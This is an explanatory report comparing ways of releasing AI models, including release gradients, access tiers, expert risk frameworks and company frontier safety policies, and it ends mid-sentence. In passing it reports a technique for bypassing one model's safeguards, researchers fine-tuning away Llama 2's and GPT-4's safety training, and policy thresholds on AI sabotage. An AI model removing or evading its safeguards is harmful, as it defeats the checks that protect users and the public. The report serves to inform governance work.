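# Deciding how to release an AI model by its attributes and its audience

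## What is released, to whom, and in what stages

Releasing an AI model means giving people outside the organisation that built it some way to use, study or copy it. A developer can let a few testers send questions to a model on the developer's servers, or post the model online for anyone to download. Most releases fall somewhere between these, and several developers now give different people different access to the same model. Public debate still tends to describe releases as either "open" or "closed". A developer can instead decide how to release a model by its attributes and its audience: what the model can do, who its intended users are, how much people want it, how far along its development is, and what resources the developer and the users have.

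### The parts of a model

A model's weights are a very long list of numbers. Training sets these numbers, and they determine the model's output for any input, according to a 2024 report on widely available weights by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Someone with only the code would have to pay for the training again, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts.

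An AI system includes code, data, documentation and an interface as well as the model's weights. *Technical Readout* (Marda, 2024), which draws on a meeting of about 40 experts convened by Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, divides these components further. Training code is separate from inference code, which runs the finished model. The data include web-scale text for the first round of training, smaller sets for fine-tuning (extra training for a particular task or behaviour), and test sets. Documentation covers things like the intended use and the origin of the data. The interface may be a chat window or an application programming interface (API), through which other software can send requests.

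Marda also lists guardrails. Developers train some of them into the model's weights, using examples of what to refuse. Others run outside the model, as handwritten filters or as a second model that checks requests and answers. This matters for release because a developer who publishes the weights includes the trained-in refusals but cannot make anyone keep the outside guardrails running.

A developer can release or withhold each part of a model separately. OECD's *AI openness* gives the examples of a developer that releases its inference code but withholds its weights, and another that shares its weights with little documentation or under a gated licence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes Meta's Llama models as open-weight rather than open source because they come with weights and inference code but no training code, and under a restrictive licence. Some benefits require several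 parts to be released together. Marda notes that people may need the code, data and weights to reproduce a study.

### Six levels of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) set out the scheme that most later work builds on. It placed generative models that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 on a gradient with six levels.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
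|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and they may not know that the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Use successive versions as the developer issues them | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Enter a request on the developer's site or app and see the result | Midjourney, an image generator |
| Cloud-based or API | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes fine-tune | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
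| Downloadable | Copy the weights and run or alter them | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Copy the weights, data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

More open releases make it easier for outsiders to audit and research a model but harder for the developer to control risk. Solaiman treats gating, or selecting who gets access, as an additional choice beyond the technical ones. Both hosted and downloadable models can be gated or public, but gating a download is unreliable because an approved user can share the files.

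Staged release does not quite fit among the six levels, because it describes how access changes over time, while the other five describe how much access people have at a given moment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* seems to reflect this difference in its own version of the levels, which leaves staging out and lists it elsewhere as a safety measure. It also splits API access by whether users can fine-tune the model, and full openness by whether the licence restricts use. Because of the licence split, BLOOM, which a group of over 1,000 researchers built in the open, is fully open in Solaiman's classification but one level below fully open in the report's.

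### Access styles and user groups

A single scale of release levels also leaves out who gets each level of access. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes access by the part of the model on offer, the access style (what a person may do with that part) and the access group (who that person is). Groups might include the developer's staff, government institutes, outside auditors, researchers and the general public.

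The fullest list of access styles comes from Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They name five:

- sampling, which is sending prompts and reading the output, sometimes with the probabilities behind each word
- fine-tuning
- inspecting the model's internals, such as its weights or the computations it carries out on a given input
- modifying those internals
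- background information and material, such as the training data or snapshots from partway through training

Interviews and a literature review found that sampling was enough for many tests of what models can do. Research into why a model behaves as it does often required both inspecting and modifying it, and some researchers had dropped projects because they lacked access.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe outside evaluators' access as varying in the information they receive and the time they get, as well as in depth. Evaluators' time before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic.

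The idea of tailoring access to the user predates current models. In *Structured access* (2022), Shevlane proposed that developers keep a model on their own servers and control what each user can do with it, giving approved researchers deeper access. Kembery and colleagues warn, however, that one style of access can give users some of what another is meant to provide. Solaiman gives the example of GPT-3, where people queried the API to work out model sizes that OpenAI had not disclosed.

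Two products that Anthropic launched in June 2026 show how far this can go. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and only the safeguards differ, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. In late July 2026 at least four groups had different access to it:

- Members of the public could use Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for misuse, diverted most requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. At launch this happened in under 5% of sessions.
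- Business customers could build Fable 5 into their own software through the API, with the same safeguards. Some, such as the payments company Stripe, had tested it before the launch.
- A small set of vetted cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.
- AISI ran Mythos 5 with no safety filters in a hacking test from 25 to 28 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

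Anthropic describes the safety institute's access as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. A filter that blocks dangerous requests also prevents evaluators from seeing what the model could do without it. Access depends on what users need the model for as well as who they are. Anthropic planned a further programme for biologists that would remove the biology safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones, so that a researcher trusted with viruses would not also get help with software exploits.

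The members of a group can change from one version to the next. AISI received no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, although similar US bodies did, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that only selected US organisations could use that version at first.

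### What a developer can take back

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. It was acting on a report of a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Every user got the fix at once because every request still went through a service that Anthropic controlled.

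None of this is possible once the weights are published. Anyone who downloads them can copy, alter, run and share them. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point where anyone could stop the copying. According to NTIA, a developer that publishes weights can neither rescind access nor moderate use, and it does not see what users do with the model because they run it on their own computers. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Users can also remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it.

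Two measures can limit this loss of control, though neither can recall copies already downloaded. Sites such as Hugging Face, which host most open-weight models, can delete a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that this deters many casual misusers but not determined ones. NTIA adds that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which can be the target of legal takedown requests.

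Hosted access does not give a developer full control either. In 2022 the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer, Stability AI, opened a hosted version as the first step of a staged release. Users can share logins. Competitors can train their own models on a hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation, which Fable 5's classifiers also try to catch. Switching a model off does not remove the code or advice it has already produced. Still, a developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time but can never recall them, which is a strong reason to put the download last in any staged plan.

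### Why "open" and "closed" are too coarse

That irreversible step is the strongest reason to classify releases as open or closed, and any scheme that obscured it would be worse than those two labels. But the labels settle little else about a release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 analysis of risks and alternatives, called the choice between them "a false dichotomy".

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found in *Beyond the Binary* that, among the ten open-weight text generators most downloaded from Hugging Face, some were about 400 times larger than others. A rule for "open-weight models" would treat a small model that runs on a laptop the same as one that needs a rack of specialised chips. The label is also a weak guide to how capable a model is, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed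 ones.

Closed models differ just as much in who may use them and for what. Anyone can sign up for Midjourney and make pictures. When OpenAI announced its Astra model in September 2026, it planned to release the model generally but reserve the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a group of testers, and open a programme for defenders later. OpenAI had already begun such a scheme in February. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes how it combined baseline safeguards for all users with a pilot of wider access for defensive work.

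Five attributes pick up much of what the two words miss. Each has a plausible link to risk, and for most of them the link can run either way:

- Capability: a model that can find and exploit software flaws offers an attacker more than one that can only draft emails, though it adds less danger if other available tools already do the same.
- Intended users: access for vetted defenders alone lowers the chance of misuse, provided that the vetting works and the access does not leak.
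- Demand: the more people use a model, the more chances there are for harm, but heavy use may also bring faults to light sooner.
- Phase of development: an early version may lack the safety training and testing of the finished product, while showing it to a few outsiders leaves time to repair what they find.
- Resources: a rich developer can afford to host, monitor and patch a model where a poor one may not, and users without expensive hardware cannot run a large model even when its weights are free.

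The attributes are correlated, so it is hard to tell which of them cause risk and which only accompany it. For example, models with more parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) tend to be more capable, which should raise the risk of publishing them, but fewer people can run them, which should lower it.

Solaiman's sample has the same problem on a larger scale. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly towards the open end of her gradient. The more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed, and the most open releases came from smaller organisations founded on the principle of openness. Because capability, the developer's wealth and the form of release were correlated, anyone who compared the harm from open and closed models in those years would also have been comparing small models with large ones and small organisations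 with rich companies. They could not have told from the comparison alone which difference mattered.

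## Frameworks drawn up by expert judgement

Several groups have relied on expert judgement because there are few releases to compare and their attributes are hard to separate. Experts list what might make a release riskier, reason about each item, and arrange the results as a grid or a set of tiers. Five frameworks of this kind differ mainly in the information a developer must supply. One requires only the level of access, while others require details of the model, its users or its purpose.

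### What the two camps agree on

These frameworks assume that supporters of open models and supporters of closed ones agree on enough to use the same scheme. In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, tested this by bringing experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to Italy for several days. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024) sets out what the 18 signatories agreed on. They agreed that open and closed models both have a legitimate place, and that for the vast majority of models released by then, broad public access had caused no known harm that outweighed its apparent benefits. They also agreed that some models, mostly future ones, could still need a narrower release, and that the decision should depend on marginal risk and marginal benefit, meaning what a release adds to what people can already do.

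*Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the R Street Institute, another US think tank, describes a similar consensus. Few people want to make everything open or abandon openness, and most of the remaining argument is about how to combine open and closed approaches.

The agreement is fairly limited. Carnegie's group agreed that the real debate is about where to draw lines in specific cases, but instead of drawing any, it listed 17 open questions, starting with how much releasing a model's weights affects its benefits and harms.

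### Rating each level of access

Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, uses the level of access as the only input. The report comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank based in Silicon Valley. It adapts Solaiman's gradient into seven levels. One addition is the publication of a technical paper without the model. Another is a "modular" API, which shows researchers some of a model's components but does not let them alter it. Brammer and a working group rated six risks at each level:

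| Risk | Fully closed | Paper only | Query API | Modular API | Gated download | Ungated download | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom (developers cut corners to keep up) | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Malicious use | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Capability overhang (abilities the developer did not foresee) | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
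| Compliance failure (users ignore rules and safeguards) | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Human out of the loop (the model acts with nobody checking) | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Reinforcing bias | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

A developer reads down the column for the release it is considering and gets six risk ratings, with no rule for combining them and no matching ratings for benefits. The steps on the scale have no fixed size, so adding up the ratings would not give a total risk.

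In most rows, the ratings rise from left to right, but the rating for the risk of reinforcing bias fluctuates. Wider access exposes more people to a model's biases but also helps outsiders find them. A query API gets the worst rating because it can reach millions of people, as ChatGPT did, without letting them see inside the model. Downloads get a better rating because users can inspect more of the model and fewer people have the hardware to run it. Their rating is still not "low" because the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

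So for this risk, the level of access is a proxy for the number of users and how much they can see. The number of users should matter for malicious use as well, since a service with millions of users probably has more bad actors. Yet Brammer rates the risk of malicious use through a query API as only low-medium, based on the skill and money that misuse would take. If the group had counted users in both rows, the row for malicious use might have been uneven too.

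Brammer describes bias as the only risk that fluctuates, but the ratings in two other rows also dip between the paper and the query API. Some of the evidence also fits more than one column. To support the "high" rating for malicious use of fully open models, Brammer cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model for less than $200. The researchers needed the model's weights, but the model did not have to be fully open. Meta requires people to apply for access to Llama, according to R Street Institute, which makes it closer to a gated download, so the experiment also supports a high rating for gated downloads.

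The matrix also leaves out differences in capability. It covers "highly capable" models as a class, so two models with the same access get the same six ratings even if one is far better at hacking.

### Sorting by type of model and phase of release

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies, universities and civil society groups, starts from the model instead. The online tool in Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* asks the developer to choose one of three types:

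- Specialised models do one narrow task and have little potential for harm. Music generators are an example.
- Advanced models include chatbots, code generators, voice and image generators, and narrow models for sensitive fields such as biology.
- Frontier models go well beyond the current state of the art.

The developer then chooses one of four release types. Open access means releasing at least the weights, and restricted access means offering the model through an API or a hosted service. The other two are closer to phases of development. In closed development, only staff and a few outside testers can use the model. A research release shares a demonstration or an unfinished model so that others can build on it. A developer that plans a phased rollout chooses its current phase and uses the tool again at the next one. It should also use the tool again after a major update, such as adding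 video to a text model.

The tool then produces a list of up to 22 guidelines, most of them with baseline practices and recommended extras. The lists generally grow with the model's capability and availability. The exception is a frontier model with open access, which has no list. For that combination, Partnership on AI advises developers to begin with staged rollouts and restricted access, and to consider opening the model once they have shown adequate safeguards. For the other 11 combinations, the developer has already decided how to release the model, and the tool lists the duties that come with that decision.

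At least one of those duties may be impossible to meet at present. The baseline for open models includes safety features that users cannot easily remove. Özcan and colleagues reviewed techniques meant to do this, such as training a model to resist tampering, and found them promising but still at an early stage.

### Sorting by user

None of this settles who should get access. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) addresses that question with an Access Assessment Matrix, which crosses four user groups (governments and safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public) with four access styles (chat, a sampling API, a fine-tuning API, and downloadable weights). Each of the 16 cells gets one of three verdicts: strong evidence suggests that access would be safe and highly beneficial, more research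 is needed, or the risks might outweigh the benefits.

The matrix is a template. Its published values are hypothetical and describe no real model, so it offers no evidence about who should have access to what. Its main contribution is a procedure for filling in the cells:

1. Test what the model can do under each access style, since fine-tuning may bring out abilities that chat does not.
2. Profile each group by its goals, skill, time and resources.
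3. Commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking access, including how strong the evidence must be and who is accountable for the decision.
4. Review the decision as uses and technology change.

If the evidence is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest a trial period on a closely monitored API. They also consider the downsides of refusing access, such as slower safety research. Revoking access has little effect once weights have been downloaded, so they advise special caution about releasing weights.

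Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose that openness should grow with demonstrated safety. Anyone could still download most models. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank vets applicants for its health data. Other users could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the raw weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

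This proposal describes the tiers but leaves the thresholds between them to AI safety institutes and specialists in fields like biosecurity. Model weights shared under the tier for credentialed researchers could also leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did a week after Meta began taking requests for access, according to Brammer.

### Sorting by purpose, with regulators in charge

The most recent of the five frameworks takes the decision away from developers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want national AI safety institutes and an international standards body to run a system with three tiers:

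| Tier | Purpose | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning about AI | Broad and possibly anonymous, with open weights |
| 2 | Research and development | Registration and identity checks that tighten with capability |
| 3 | Frontier work | Vetted organisations only, with full records and no public weights |

A regulator would rate each system on four axes: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and demonstrated safety. The highest rating decides the tier. For example, a coding agent that follows a plan with human checkpoints is level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 4, while one that works for long periods with authority to act is level 3. The higher autonomy rating pushes the agent towards Tier 3 even if its capability alone would put it in Tier 2.

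Taking the highest rating biases the system towards restriction. Suppose a model belongs in Tier 1 on all four axes, and each rating has an independent 10% chance of coming out too high. The chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so about one such model in three would end up in a tier that is too strict. That may be reasonable if missing a danger is much worse than restricting a model needlessly, but deciding so is a value judgement.

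A model's declared purpose affects its tier less than the tier names suggest, because purpose can only move a model up. A developer cannot get a powerful model into Tier 1 by calling it a teaching aid, since its capability rating would override the label. A small model offered for teaching could be in Tier 1, but the same model offered for research would be in Tier 2 or higher. Different rules would then apply to it, even though it is no more dangerous and a researcher could download the teaching version anyway.

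Toh and Jain also state the framework mathematically. They write the breadth of access as a number X between 0 (no access) and 1 (anonymous download for anyone). X may not exceed a ceiling B. The ceiling never rises as capability, autonomy or potential consequences increase, and it never falls as demonstrated safety increases. One way to define it is:

B = the largest X for which expected risk ≤ R_max

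R_max is the amount of risk that the regulator will tolerate. The paper gives the direction of each effect but not its size. Its curves are illustrative, and it does not estimate the risk function from data, so two regulators could accept every equation and still disagree about whether to allow a particular download.

### Which attributes the frameworks use

The five frameworks overlap most on capability and users:

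| Framework | Capability | Intended users | Demand | Phase of development | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IST matrix | No, covers highly capable models as one class | Partly, through gating | Only for bias | No | Yes, in the reasoning behind the ratings |
| Partnership on AI grid | Yes | Partly, as testers or the public | No | Yes | No |
| Access Assessment Matrix | Yes, for each access style | Yes | No | Partly, through trials and reviews | Yes, for users |
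| Centre for Future Generations tiers | Yes | Yes, for restricted tiers | No | Partly, through staged release | Partly, as a cost to developers |
| Toh and Jain's tiers | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, through provisional tiers | No |

Four of the five frameworks leave out demand, and the fifth, the IST matrix, counts it only for bias. Kembery and Reed consider what each group needs, but not how many people would use the model. A framework without demand cannot distinguish a model used by a few hundred specialists from one used by millions of people.

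The Partnership on AI grid and Toh and Jain's tiers also leave out resources. Both include training compute, but only as a sign of capability, and neither accounts for whether the developer can afford to monitor the model or whether users can afford to run it. A start-up and a giant company that make the same choices in the Partnership on AI tool get the same list of duties. Solaiman and colleagues examined such practical variables in 2025.

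Resources can also be a poor basis for sorting users. R Street Institute points to ChatGPT, which at the time had a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $200 a month, with newer models and features in the paid tiers. A user's budget has no clear link to their intentions, so tiers like these can exclude researchers with little money while admitting criminals who can pay.

### One model in two frameworks

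Suppose a company has trained a coding model that writes software about as well as the best public models and, in tests, finds some security flaws. The model comes with a program that lets it run commands on a user's computer. The company wants to publish the weights.

To use the Partnership on AI grid, the company must first choose a model type. The tool lists code generation as an example of an advanced model. If the company classifies its model as advanced on that basis, it can publish the weights as long as it follows the guidelines for advanced open models. It would have to test the model with its own staff and outside experts, check whether others could remove the safeguards through further training, issue a licence that forbids harmful uses, and monitor public feedback for signs of problems.

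But one sign of a frontier model is that the developer lets it take actions directly in the real world, and running commands seems to count. The test on the website is whether "any" of the signs apply, while under a separate checklist in Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), a model could qualify if it meets "at least some" of them. The website's advice for a model that does not fit one category is to choose the higher type. If the company does that, it should not publish the weights yet. Under the checklist, it would start with limited trials of a hosted version, then check users' identity or eligibility, cap their usage and filter content.

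The company could avoid the frontier label by publishing the weights without the program that runs commands. The tool's question is about interfaces the developer releases, so the answer would become no. Anyone who downloaded the weights could connect them to a similar program, which is one of the changes Toh and Jain expect downloaders to make. The more open release would therefore get lighter treatment, even though the capability was the same.

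In the Access Assessment Matrix the company has to reach 16 verdicts. Suppose its tests show that the model refuses most harmful requests in chat, that fine-tuning weakens those refusals, and that the model then finds more security flaws. It might fill in the matrix like this, where "study" means that the question needs more research:

| User group | Chat | Sampling API | Fine-tuning API | Weights |
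|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and safety institutes | Grant | Grant | Grant | Study |
| Trusted auditors and partners | Grant | Grant | Grant | Study |
| Research community | Grant | Grant | Study | Withhold |
| Public | Grant | Study | Withhold | Withhold |

The answers differ most if the company treats its model as advanced. The grid then allows public weights with conditions, while this version of the matrix withholds them. If the company treats the model as a frontier one, both frameworks rule out public weights for now. The matrix also gives auditors, but not the public, access to the fine-tuning API. The grid calls for controlled access for outside testers but does not cover each combination of group and access style. The matrix, however, does not list any post-release duties.

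Testers can settle some of the steps by checking whether the model runs commands and measuring how many more flaws it finds after fine-tuning. Other steps rest on opinion, because someone using the grid must decide whether one frontier sign is enough and what counts as a significant advance. The matrix also requires opinions about who is trustworthy, how many members of the public would misuse fine-tuning, and how much extra risk the benefits justify. A company with the same test results could mark public weights "grant" if it thought existing tools already gave attackers the same help.

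### How experts made the frameworks

The IST matrix and the Partnership on AI guidance drew on the widest range of people. For the matrix, Brammer used staff research, interviews, a survey of AI companies, think tanks, governments and universities, and closed-door meetings of a working group. The group revised the matrix over many rounds of debate. Partnership on AI worked with more than 40 institutions, starting with its steering committee in 2022 and continuing with workshops in 2023. It then asked for public comments and expanded its advice on open models in response.

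Smaller groups wrote the other three frameworks. Two research fellows wrote the Access Assessment Matrix. Three researchers at one think tank wrote the tiered proposal, drawing on existing research and policy. Toh and Jain, who work at a foundation concerned with AI safety, also developed their tiers from existing research.

A broad group of experts is good at noticing what a single author would miss. It can also show which rules developers might accept, which is useful for voluntary guidance. Of the 15 people named in Partnership on AI's working group, eight worked for companies that build AI models, so the guidance probably reflects what those companies considered workable. Their involvement is better evidence that developers can follow the rules than that the rules are strict enough.

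Discussion cannot supply missing data either. Brammer acknowledges that the matrix's row on taking humans out of the loop is the working group's best estimate, because no known study had found a case of a model doing this. Brammer also describes the row on capability overhang as partly speculative, because nobody can assess an ability before discovering it. A single agreed rating also doesn't show how far the experts disagreed beforehand.

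Experts can reach different conclusions by starting from different parts of a problem. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies of Sciences studied specialised tools for biological design, while the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, mainly studied general language models. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise, but RAND treated the danger as much more urgent. A developer who consulted only one report might choose a different threshold depending on which one it was.

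Some of the same people and ideas are behind several of the frameworks, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. This applies to the warnings in several of them against publishing the weights of the most capable models. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI contributed to both the IST report and the Partnership on AI guidance. Elizabeth Seger contributed to the IST report and signed the Carnegie paper, as did Solaiman, whose gradient Brammer adapted. None of the five frameworks checks its categories against a record of past releases and the harm that followed.

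### Whether publishing weights is the only choice that matters

Critics could object that these levels and groups distract from the one decision a developer cannot reverse. Toh and Jain add that safety tests do not carry over to altered copies. After a model passes its tests, other people can fine-tune it, merge it with another model or build it into an agent, and nobody has to test the results before using them.

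Brammer's ratings fit this objection better than the word "gradient" suggests. The experts rate the risks of compliance failure and of taking humans out of the loop as low at all four levels where users cannot download the model, and higher once they can, so the ratings seem to jump at that point rather than rise gradually. However, the ratings record the experts' belief that control matters, so they are not independent evidence that it does.

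One reply is that how much it matters to release a model's weights depends on the model. The weights of a simple music generator are as impossible to recall as those of a frontier model, but few people would worry about them. So a developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider its capability and whether people can already get something similar elsewhere, as well as the fact that the release is irreversible.

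Keeping the weights private does not guarantee control. Bateman and colleagues point out that a closed model that users can customise heavily loses much of its safety advantage if nobody monitors it properly. Likewise, an open-weight model that costs too much to run does not broaden access much. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed safeguards from GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, but they note that the provider can at least detect and stop this kind of attack.

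A third reply is that weights are only one part of an AI system. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma list eight parts, including computing power, system prompts and the people involved. The openness of each part affects safety, innovation, democratic control and national security differently. The three criticise policymakers for treating openness as a single feature, citing NTIA's 2024 report, which focused almost entirely on weights, as an example. They think treating openness as all-or-nothing also makes a ban on open models seem more plausible than it should. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* also argues that a model's risk depends on its safeguards, moderation and governance as well as its weights.

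This last reply works better for transparency and competition than for misuse. A developer can replace a system prompt after publishing it, but it cannot replace copies of the weights that others have downloaded. The objection is right that publishing weights needs a separate decision and stronger evidence. Partnership on AI's advice on frontier models and Kembery and Reed's caution about downloads both reflect this. But a developer that keeps the weights private must still decide whether the public gets the same hacking abilities as vetted defenders, a decision Anthropic made for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

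### Whether anyone can draw principled lines

A spectrum may not help anyone make a decision, even if it describes releases better than two labels do. Capability and trust in a user both increase gradually, so any threshold will separate two models that are almost the same. Vague words in the frameworks, such as "significant", "trusted" and "adequate", often obscure this problem. A developer that wants to publish can interpret them generously, while a cautious one can use them to justify almost any restriction.

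Some of the lines between access styles are sharper than this suggests. Whether a developer can revoke access, whether it can see how people use the model, and whether users can alter the model are all matters of fact. They do not depend on where someone chooses to divide a scale, so they give a principled basis for distinguishing access styles.

A capability threshold is harder to set because it has to be partly a convention, but it can still be useful. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is not meaningfully safer than one of 51, yet a fixed limit lets drivers know the rule and lets the police enforce it. Bateman and colleagues accept that release decisions depend partly on people's tolerance for risk, which is a value judgement. They ask decision-makers to apply their standards consistently, explain them openly and consider society's interests as well as profit. Kembery and Reed would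 have developers decide in advance how strong the evidence must be, which makes it harder to adjust the standard after seeing the results.

Speed limits are an imperfect comparison because police can measure speed more reliably than anyone can measure how much harm a model makes possible. The reference point also keeps moving. Partnership on AI defines frontier models relative to the current state of the art, so a model can leave that category because its competitors improve. Removing it makes sense if the newer models already give attackers the same help, since the older model adds little risk. It makes less sense if the newer models are available only to vetted users, because publishing the older one could give everyone else an ability they did not have.

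## What company policies and laws make release depend on

The developers of the most capable models publish frontier safety policies, which describe what a company will do once a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. These policies depend mainly on capability, which someone has to test for. Several governments have also written thresholds into law, based mainly on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model) and sometimes on the developer's revenue.

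### How an if-then policy works

A frontier safety policy is a set of conditional promises. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model. There are usually four steps:

1. Evaluation: the developer tests the model. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of asking novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without the model, and measuring how much the model raises their success rate.
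2. Capability threshold: the developer compares the results with a level of ability that it described in advance.
3. Required safeguard: if the model has reached that level, the developer adds protections, such as filters on answers, monitoring, or tighter security around the weights.
4. Release decision: senior staff judge whether the safeguards are good enough, then release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

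Whether a model has crossed a threshold is often a judgement call. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and required more subjective assessment than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which is close to what crossing the threshold would have required.

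In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current in early December, separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

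The rewrite also changed how the policy defines safeguards. Earlier versions listed specific controls for each level. For future capability levels, Anthropic now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. This is more flexible, since nobody knows which controls will work on models that don't exist yet. But an outsider can check whether a filter is running much more easily than they can judge whether an argument is "strong".

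### Four policies compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* have a similar structure. Companies revise these texts often, so the dates in the table matter. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) | Meta (February 2025) |
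|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which capabilities count | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, AI research, deceptive behaviour | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking |
| Whether safeguards change with access or users | Yes, trusted users can get exemptions from filters | Yes, limiting access to trusted users can count as a safeguard | Partly, a key check comes before general availability | Partly, a high-risk model stays with a small internal team |
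| Whether competitors can change the decision | Yes, towards more caution or less | Yes, under stated conditions | Yes, for some safeguards | Yes, through the definition of the threshold |

All four policies cover chemical and biological weapons. Hacking is a main category in three of them, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers it. Yet hacking ability was a main reason Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to vetted defenders and Fable 5 to everyone else, which was one of its most important release restrictions of 2026. Someone who read only the thresholds would not have predicted that restriction, though Anthropic notes that the policy is only one part of its approach to safety.

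One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on use as well as ability. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets and that could carry out sabotage. A model could cross this threshold without getting any better, because a company gave it more work and more permissions. The threshold therefore includes something like demand, which most of the experts' frameworks left out, although it concerns how much an organisation depends on the model rather than how many customers the model has.

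The policies also set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. The thresholds often also specify a type of attacker, such as a person with an undergraduate science degree or a team with millions of dollars, so they are partly about users.

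Anthropic's rules on access have distinguished between user groups since October 2024. At that time, the company required a model for general access to withstand intensive attempts to break its safeguards. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, it instead required both access controls and monitoring. It planned to vet partners on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their intended use was.

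Company policies affect open weights mostly indirectly. Filters and monitoring do not carry over to downloaded copies, so a developer whose model has crossed a threshold could publish the weights only if it had another convincing argument that attackers would gain little. Anthropic's policy does not discuss publishing weights as an option, and treats outsiders getting hold of them as theft. Meta is known for open-weight models, but its framework still bars the release of a model in the "high" risk category until further safeguards have reduced the risk.

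### When a competitor releases first

All four companies' policies allow them to take other developers' behaviour into account. Meta's threshold is whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, so a model does not meet it if another available model already gives attackers the same help. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind says that some safeguards are worthwhile only if the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on what others do.

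Anthropic's version has commitments for three situations:

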